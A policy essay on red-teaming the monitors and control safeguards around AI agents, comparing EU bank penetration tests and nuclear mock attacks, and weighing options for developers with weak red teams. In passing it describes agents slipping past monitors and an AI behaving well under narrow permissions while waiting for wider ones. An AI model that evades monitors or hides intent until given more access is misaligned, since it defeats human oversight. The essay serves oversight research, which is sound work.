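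The second exemption is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, since a strict rule would either halt releases or push developers towards unqualified testers. But it also gives signatories less reason to offer evaluators good terms. A signatory that advertises four days of access on short notice and gets no suitable applicants has arguably searched and failed. A regulator could ask to see the terms of the call for evaluators as well as its dates.

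The chapter also bars signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluators' permission. This keeps an evaluator's questions out of training data. In a control evaluation, the evaluators must give that permission for at least some runs, because the monitor under test works by recording and analysing what the agent does. They can still forbid the developer from using the records for training.

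### What banks must do

The EU has stricter rules for staged attacks on financial companies. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act of 2022, companies that the authorities select must undergo threat-led penetration tests at least every three years. The testers imitate attackers who plausibly threaten the company, and they attack the live systems behind its important functions without most of the defenders knowing about the test. A 2025 delegated regulation adds detailed requirements.

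| | Financial tests | AI code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Experience of external testers | A manager with at least five years in this kind of testing, and at least two others with two years each | Indicators such as a doctorate, a widely used evaluation method or three years' relevant work |
| Track record | At least five references from earlier assignments | No set number |
| Length | At least 12 weeks of active attack | 20 business days as an example, including preparation and analysis |
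| Internal testers | Allowed for some companies, with an external team at least every third test; the most significant banks must always use external testers | Allowed, alongside external evaluators unless an exemption applies |

Three testers working full time for twelve weeks, or 60 business days, would spend 180 person-days on the attack. That is more than twice the 80 person-days in one round of the illustrative control programme, and those 80 also have to cover preparation and reporting.

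The financial rules can't carry over to AI unchanged. A bank's critical systems change more slowly than an AI company's models, so three years between tests would be far too long. Penetration testing is also an established profession with enough practitioners for a regulator to demand five references. Almost nobody would qualify if the AI code required testers to have attacked the monitoring of AI agents five times before.

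The rule on internal testers is easier to adapt. A developer with its own red team could bring in outsiders for every third round, or once or twice a year if it runs four rounds annually. In finance, the authority must also approve the internal testers and be satisfied that the company has enough resources and has avoided conflicts of interest. An outside supplier must always provide the intelligence about likely attackers, so that the company's staff don't decide alone which threats to test. An AI developer could similarly let an outsider choose the attack goals even when its own engineers carry out the attacks.

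### A shared attack team for nuclear plants

American nuclear plants stage mock armed attacks to test their guards. In 2003 the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, criticised these exercises because plants used more guards than on a normal day, and the attackers carried rubber guns and had no training in terrorist tactics. Repelling such an attack therefore showed little about a plant's defences.

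The industry then created a composite adversary force, a trained attack team that travels from plant to plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets standards for the team and evaluates the exercises. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 requires an exercise at each plant at least every three years. With more than 50 sites, that means at least 17 exercises a year, which is enough to keep a permanent team in practice and gives it more experience than any single plant could give its own mock attackers.

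The arrangement had a conflict of interest from the start. The industry's trade association chose Wackenhut, a security company, to manage the attackers. Wackenhut also supplied the guards at about half of the plants, so in many exercises it was responsible for both sides. The 2005 law required the commission to mitigate such conflicts. The commission requires a clear separation between the attack team and the plants' guard forces, and team members may not attack the plant where they normally work.

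The most useful part of this history for AI developers is the pairing of a shared team with a regulator that sets the team's standards and makes every plant take part. The shared team supplied the skill, and the regulator gave the team steady work and some protection from the companies that paid for it. A voluntary shared team for AI would have neither the steady work nor the protection, and the developers most in need of a test could decline one.

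### What a lent red team would learn

Nuclear operators lose little if a visiting attacker sees how another plant arranges its guards, but AI companies compete over much of what a control red team has to see. Reuters reported in October 2026 that AI companies already fear embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, and a lent red team would be made up of a rival's own staff.

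| What the team sees | What a competitor could learn from it | A way to contain it |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' tasks and logs | Research plans, and how far the company has automated its work | An isolated copy with invented projects |
| An unreleased model | Its abilities and likely release date | The recipient's staff run the model and report only what the safeguards caught |
| The monitor's code and thresholds | How much the company spends on oversight and what it overlooks | Work on the recipient's premises and devices |
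| Weaknesses not yet repaired | Ways to harm the company or its reputation | Findings go only to the recipient, which repairs them before any wider report |

Each of these measures makes the test weaker. Invented projects may lack the shortcut that an agent would find in the real ones. If the recipient's staff run the model, the visitors can't adjust their attack as they watch it work. Confidentiality terms don't stop the visitors from remembering what they saw, so the recipient might also ask for a cooling-off period in which they don't work on competing products. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A three-month period would keep a lender's four engineers off their usual projects for much longer than the 20 days of the test.

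Information would leak in the other direction too. The recipient's engineers would watch the visiting red team attack a monitor that the sharing developer also uses. Any attack that works may also work against the sharing developer's copy, so the developer would be showing a competitor how to defeat its own safeguards. It could repair its copy first, but that takes time. It could also tell its staff to hold back their best attacks, but the recipient might then think its safeguards are stronger than they are.

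The nearest precedent avoided most of these problems because it tested much less. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models. Neither had to show the other its monitors, permissions or staff procedures, so the exercise revealed little of commercial value but also couldn't test the safeguards around the companies' own agents.

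A further difficulty with a pool of red-teamers from several developers, modelled on the nuclear force, is that few members could test any one developer. The nuclear rule bars people from attacking their own workplace because they might go easy on it. AI developers would also want to keep out rivals' employees, who in a small industry would be nearly everyone else in the pool. A shared team would work better with permanent staff, including former employees of the developers who have served a cooling-off period. The sharing developer could then brief that team on its techniques and past attacks without entering the recipient's building.

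## What can a developer do that cannot field a strong red team?

A developer with no strong red team, and no outside team it can hire in time, can rely on the sharing developer's result, assume that its own result is too favourable, restrict its agents, or wait until someone can test the safeguards properly. Each is sound only under certain conditions. These options matter to large developers too, because many of them publish little evidence of strong testing.

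### What developers publish about their testing

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, compared what eight developers had disclosed about elicitation. A companion sheet compared their use of outside testers before release. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, repeated both comparisons with evidence up to 3 June and added the French company Mistral.

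| | November 2025, eight developers | June 2026, nine developers |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation methods reported | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | The same three, Meta and xAI |
| Outside testing before release reported | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI |

These comparisons measure disclosure rather than ability. xAI is in the 2025 list of outside testing only because it answered the institute's survey, and it didn't name its testers. It didn't return the 2026 survey, so it may have changed only how much it disclosed. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Both comparisons also concern tests of dangerous capabilities, not control evaluations.

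In the 2026 answers, the longest continuous access that OpenAI or Google DeepMind gave any outside evaluator was between two and three weeks, or at most 15 business days. The EU's code of practice gives 20 business days as an example. OpenAI's outside testers finished only after the company had deployed the model broadly among its own staff, so any harm its agents were capable of inside the company could have happened before the tests ended. The institute also looked for independent experts who had checked a developer's own evaluations, and found no mention of any at the nine companies. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, but the auditor will check whether they followed their safety frameworks, not how well their red teams attack.

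The frameworks themselves promise little red-teaming. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores 12 of them against 65 criteria, many of which come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company scored above 10 per cent for open-ended red-teaming, which looks for kinds of risk that nobody has listed in advance. For measures against loss of control, the median score was 6 per cent. Only three companies scored anything for having outsiders verify their safeguards against misuse: OpenAI and G42 with 25 per cent each, and Anthropic with 10. (The non-profit that did the scoring, SaferAI, had helped to write G42's framework.)

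The scores cover written commitments, and practice may be better or worse. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Some companies, including Anthropic in February 2026, have also revised their frameworks since they were scored. Still, a recipient developer can't work out from public documents how strong a sharing developer's red team was, so it has to ask.

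### Relying on the sharing developer's result

The EU code has a formal test for when one model's assessment can cover another. Appendix 2 of the safety chapter (Samwald and colleagues) lets a signatory do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The comparison has four parts, and a recipient could try to apply each to safeguards.

| Condition for a model | Equivalent for safeguards | Why it is harder to meet |
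|---|---|---|
| No materially different way for the harm to happen | The recipient's agents can attempt nothing that the sharing developer's agents couldn't | Any tool or system that only the recipient has may allow a new attack |
| Benchmark scores no higher, apart from negligible differences | The model is no more capable and the safeguards are no weaker | The direct measure of the safeguards is a control evaluation, which the recipient hoped to avoid |
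| No known difference that would materially raise the risk | The same monitor, thresholds, permissions and review times | The recipient can compare only what the sharing developer discloses |
| A wide enough margin for uncertainty | An allowance for results that transfer badly | The recipient needs a record of how well earlier results transferred |

Models are easier to compare than safeguards because developers can rank them by capability. A model that scores lower than another on every relevant benchmark can probably carry out fewer attacks. Safeguards have no such ranking, so a recipient with a weaker model than the sharing developer's, half as many reviewers and one extra tool would have no formula for calculating whether its worst case is better or worse.

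The clause seems intended for easier cases. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, illustrates it with Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, three models from one company. If the company shows that Opus is safe and applies similar mitigations to the other two, it has little left to do for them. A recipient and a sharing developer usually have much less in common.

The word "known" weakens the third condition, because a recipient that asks few questions will know of few differences. Samwald and colleagues partly address this by requiring "sufficient visibility" into the reference model. They assume a signatory has this visibility into its own models, and into any model for which it holds everything needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. A sharing developer is unlikely to give a competitor its model's parameters, so few recipients could use a competitor's model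 as the reference model.

A recipient shouldn't copy every part of the test. The test allows a model that was on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025 to serve as a reference without the full assessment, provided there are no other grounds for concern. A period without known incidents is a poor substitute for a control evaluation of safeguards, because the monitors may have missed incidents.

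The argument is strongest when the recipient runs the sharing developer's model with the same agent software and the same version of the monitor, gives its agents fewer permissions, and has at least as many reviewers for each alert. Even then, the recipient should check the result in its own systems. Suppose the sharing developer's best attack succeeded 10 times in 100. The recipient repeats it 100 times, which takes little red-teaming skill, and it succeeds 30 times. Luck alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 1,000 comparisons, so the original result doesn't apply. If the attack succeeds 11 times instead, it works about equally well in both places, but a different attack might work only in the recipient's systems.

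The recipient also needs to know when the original result no longer holds. If a reference model loses its status under the code, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. That is too long for safeguards around agents already in use. A recipient could ask the sharing developer to report any new successful attack within days, and could plan in advance which permissions it would withdraw.

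### Planning for a worse figure than the measured one

A developer with a weak red team can run its own evaluation and assume that a stronger team would have got past the safeguards more often. Suppose its team's best attack succeeds 8 per cent of the time, and stronger teams have typically found rates three times as high. The developer should then plan for 24 per cent. If it had decided beforehand to accept no more than 20 per cent, the safeguards fail the evaluation, even though the measured rate was within the limit.

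The factor of three is invented. Developers could measure a real one by having a weak team and a strong team attack the same safeguards separately, and dividing the strong team's miss rate by the weak team's. Five such comparisons might look like this (these figures are also invented):

| Safeguards | Misses found by the weak team | Misses found by the strong team | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 24% | 2 |
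| B | 4% | 8% | 2 |
| C | 10% | 30% | 3 |
| D | 5% | 20% | 4 |
| E | 2% | 20% | 10 |

The median factor of three would have been too small for D and E. A developer that wanted to be right in four cases out of five would use a factor of four and plan for 32 per cent. To cover a case like E, it would have to plan for 80 per cent, and it might as well then assume that the safeguards don't work.

Real factors could vary even more. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 language-model defences with adaptive attacks, and for most of them, tripling the original figure would have given far too small a margin. Multiplying also doesn't help when a red team finds nothing, because three times zero is zero. The developer then needs a different record, one that shows what strong teams found in systems where weak teams had found nothing.

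The margin can also be too small if the developer applies it to the estimated chance of harm instead of the monitor's miss rate. Suppose serious harm requires three separate actions, and the monitor has an independent chance of missing each one. At a miss rate of 8 per cent, the agent completes all three undetected about once in 2,000 attempts; at 24 per cent, about once in 72. Tripling the miss rate makes the harm 27 times as likely, so a developer that only tripled its estimate of the harm would be far too optimistic.

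Signatories to the EU code must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. According to Samwald and colleagues, this margin must account for under-elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, improvements in capability since the test, and the chance that safeguards will be circumvented or disabled. They don't suggest how large the margin should be. Comparing weak and strong red teams would provide evidence of past accuracy, which a developer would otherwise have to guess.

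A margin is useful only if the developer has set a limit to compare the adjusted figure with. In the review of 12 frameworks, no company scored above 10 per cent for setting measurable limits on how often its safeguards against misuse may fail. A developer should set both the limit and the factor before the test. Otherwise, someone who wants the deployment to go ahead can choose a factor that keeps the adjusted figure within the limit.

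### Restricting what the agents can do

A developer can also arrange its deployment so that less depends on the evaluation. The EU code requires signatories to test mitigations more deeply the more they rely on them, which implies that a mitigation they rely on less needs less testing. If the agents could do little damage without a monitor, a weak test of the monitor matters less.

Suppose the worst an agent could do would cost $10 million with wide permissions and $200,000 with narrow ones. If the safeguards miss 8 per cent of attempts, each attempt with wide permissions has an expected cost of $800,000. With narrow permissions, an attempt costs at most $200,000 even if the safeguards miss everything. The developer is therefore better off with narrow permissions and useless safeguards than with wide permissions and the safeguards it measured. But it has to be right about the $200,000, so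 it needs to know what its agents can reach.

| Restriction | Example | What still needs testing |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer permissions | Agents may propose code changes but not install software or open network connections | Whether the limits hold for every tool the agents have |
| Less autonomy | Agents stop after an hour, and before any step that staff couldn't undo | Whether everything the agents started also stops |
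| More human review | A person reads every change to sensitive code | Whether busy reviewers notice a harmful change |

Limiting agents' permissions is the best option for a developer with a weak red team, because an ordinary engineer can try a forbidden action and see whether it fails. These tests won't find every gap, since even Anthropic had some when David Rein tested its agents' permissions. But a developer can check a list of permissions one by one, whereas a monitor has to classify actions that nobody listed in advance.

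Human review is harder to test, and its capacity is quickly used up. If a careful review takes 15 minutes and a reviewer can do six hours of it a day, three reviewers can read 72 changes a day. If the agents produce 300 a day, requiring a review of every change will only make the reviewers skim. The developer has to cap the agents' output at 72 changes a day or find more reviewers.

Developers often widen access in stages. Samwald and colleagues include this in their examples of safety mitigations, describing a company that starts with vetted users and admits more as its monitoring shows how they use the model. This works reasonably well for customers, because the behaviour of early customers is some guide to that of later ones, but less well for a system that might intend harm, which could behave perfectly under narrow permissions and wait for wider ones. A month without incidents is therefore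 a poor reason to give the agents a new permission. The developer should first test attacks that use it, which is a smaller job than testing the whole deployment, and one that a weak team may be able to do.

Restricted agents do less useful work, and staff with deadlines will ask for exceptions. Each exception widens the deployment without a test. If exceptions become common, the developer is again relying on an evaluation it had good reason to distrust.

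### Waiting, or sharing a red team

If the risk is too high even after restrictions, the developer can wait. Under the EU code, signatories may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must take measures such as withholding the model, restricting it or adding safeguards, and then assess the risks again. A recipient can apply the same rule to a single use of AI. For example, it might let agents write documentation now but keep them away from its security systems until somebody has tested the safeguards there by attacking them.

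Waiting makes most sense when the developer knows what it is waiting for, such as an outside team that can start in March or two new engineers who will need three months to learn the infrastructure. Without such a plan, the developer will face the same decision later with no better evidence and probably more pressure from competitors.

That pressure affects the largest companies too. The Future of Life Institute reported that by June 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting alternative in place. A small developer has less influence on its competitors, so it may find waiting even harder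 to justify to investors. But it can delay one internal use of agents without delaying its products.

Small developers could get a strong red team sooner by employing one together. Suppose five of them hire four people, who each work 220 days a year. The team has 880 person-days, enough for two rounds of 80 person-days at each company, with 80 days left for training. At $1,500 a person-day, each company pays $264,000 a year, compared with $240,000 for two rounds by its own staff. But the companies need to recruit only four skilled attackers between them instead of 20, and the shared team gets ten rounds of practice a year instead of two.

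The arrangement works especially well if the same developer shared its techniques with all five companies. A weakness the team finds in one company's copy of the monitor probably exists in the other four, so one round can improve the safeguards of all five. This overlap also makes the team's blind spots more dangerous, because an attack it doesn't think of may work everywhere. The companies would need to agree on how quickly the team warns the others about a weakness, and on which company it tests first when two change models in the same week. They would also face the same confidentiality problems as with a borrowed red team, though permanent staff who work for none of the five would reduce them.

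In the EU code, Samwald and colleagues recognise that developers can work more efficiently by sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure. Small and medium-sized signatories may also ask the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules, for help with external evaluations, although under the code the office only "may provide support or resources".

### Is a weak evaluation better than none?

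A developer that can manage only a weak evaluation still has reason to run one, because some serious faults are easy to find. An engineer with no skill at red teaming can discover that the monitor doesn't cover one of the company's servers, or that its alerts go to someone who has left the company. Running the evaluation also gives the developer a test environment and some practice, which will make its next evaluation better.

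The argument against running an evaluation with a weak red team is that a clean result may lead a developer to deploy a system it would otherwise have held back. Suppose 100 developers run such evaluations, and half of them have a serious weakness in their safeguards. Their red teams have a detection power of 0.2, so they find 10 of the 50 weaknesses. Those 10 developers repair the weakness, and all 100 then deploy, including the 40 whose weaknesses were missed.

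| What the developers would do without a test | Deployments with a serious weakness, no test | Deployments with a serious weakness, weak test |
|---|---|---|
| All deploy anyway | 50 | 40 |
| All hold back | 0 | 40 |

The weak test prevents 10 dangerous deployments in the first case and causes 40 in the second. For a mixed group, it reduces the number of dangerous deployments only if the share of developers that would have deployed anyway is greater than 1 − *d*, where *d* is the detection power. That share must exceed 80 per cent when *d* is 0.2 and 50 per cent when *d* is 0.5. The calculation leaves out the benefits of deployment, which would favour testing, and assumes that every developer with a clean result deploys.

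Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what developers would do without the test. The leading companies have repeatedly released models without reporting any independent review of their own evaluations, which suggests that most would go ahead anyway. Even a weak test probably helps them. But if a cautious recipient has never given its agents wide permissions, a favourable report could easily persuade it to do so.

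Weak evaluations can mislead companies, although their defenders are right that information doesn't hurt anyone who weighs it correctly. A clean result from a team with a detection power of 0.2 should barely lower a developer's estimate of the chance of a serious weakness, so no sensible developer would deploy because of it. But the person who summarises the test for the board may also want to launch, and may report that the red team found nothing without explaining its detection power. A weak test can also make a strong one harder to justify, since a manager who has already paid for an evaluation may not see why the company needs another.

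A developer can keep most of the benefit by deciding in advance that a weak evaluation may restrict a deployment but never widen it. The developer repairs any weakness the team finds or removes a permission, and if the team finds nothing, the agents keep the permissions they had. However, managers may not want to fund a test that can never justify wider permissions. The developer could therefore let a clean result count towards small, easily reversed changes, such as longer running times on an isolated system, and require a stronger red team for anything else.
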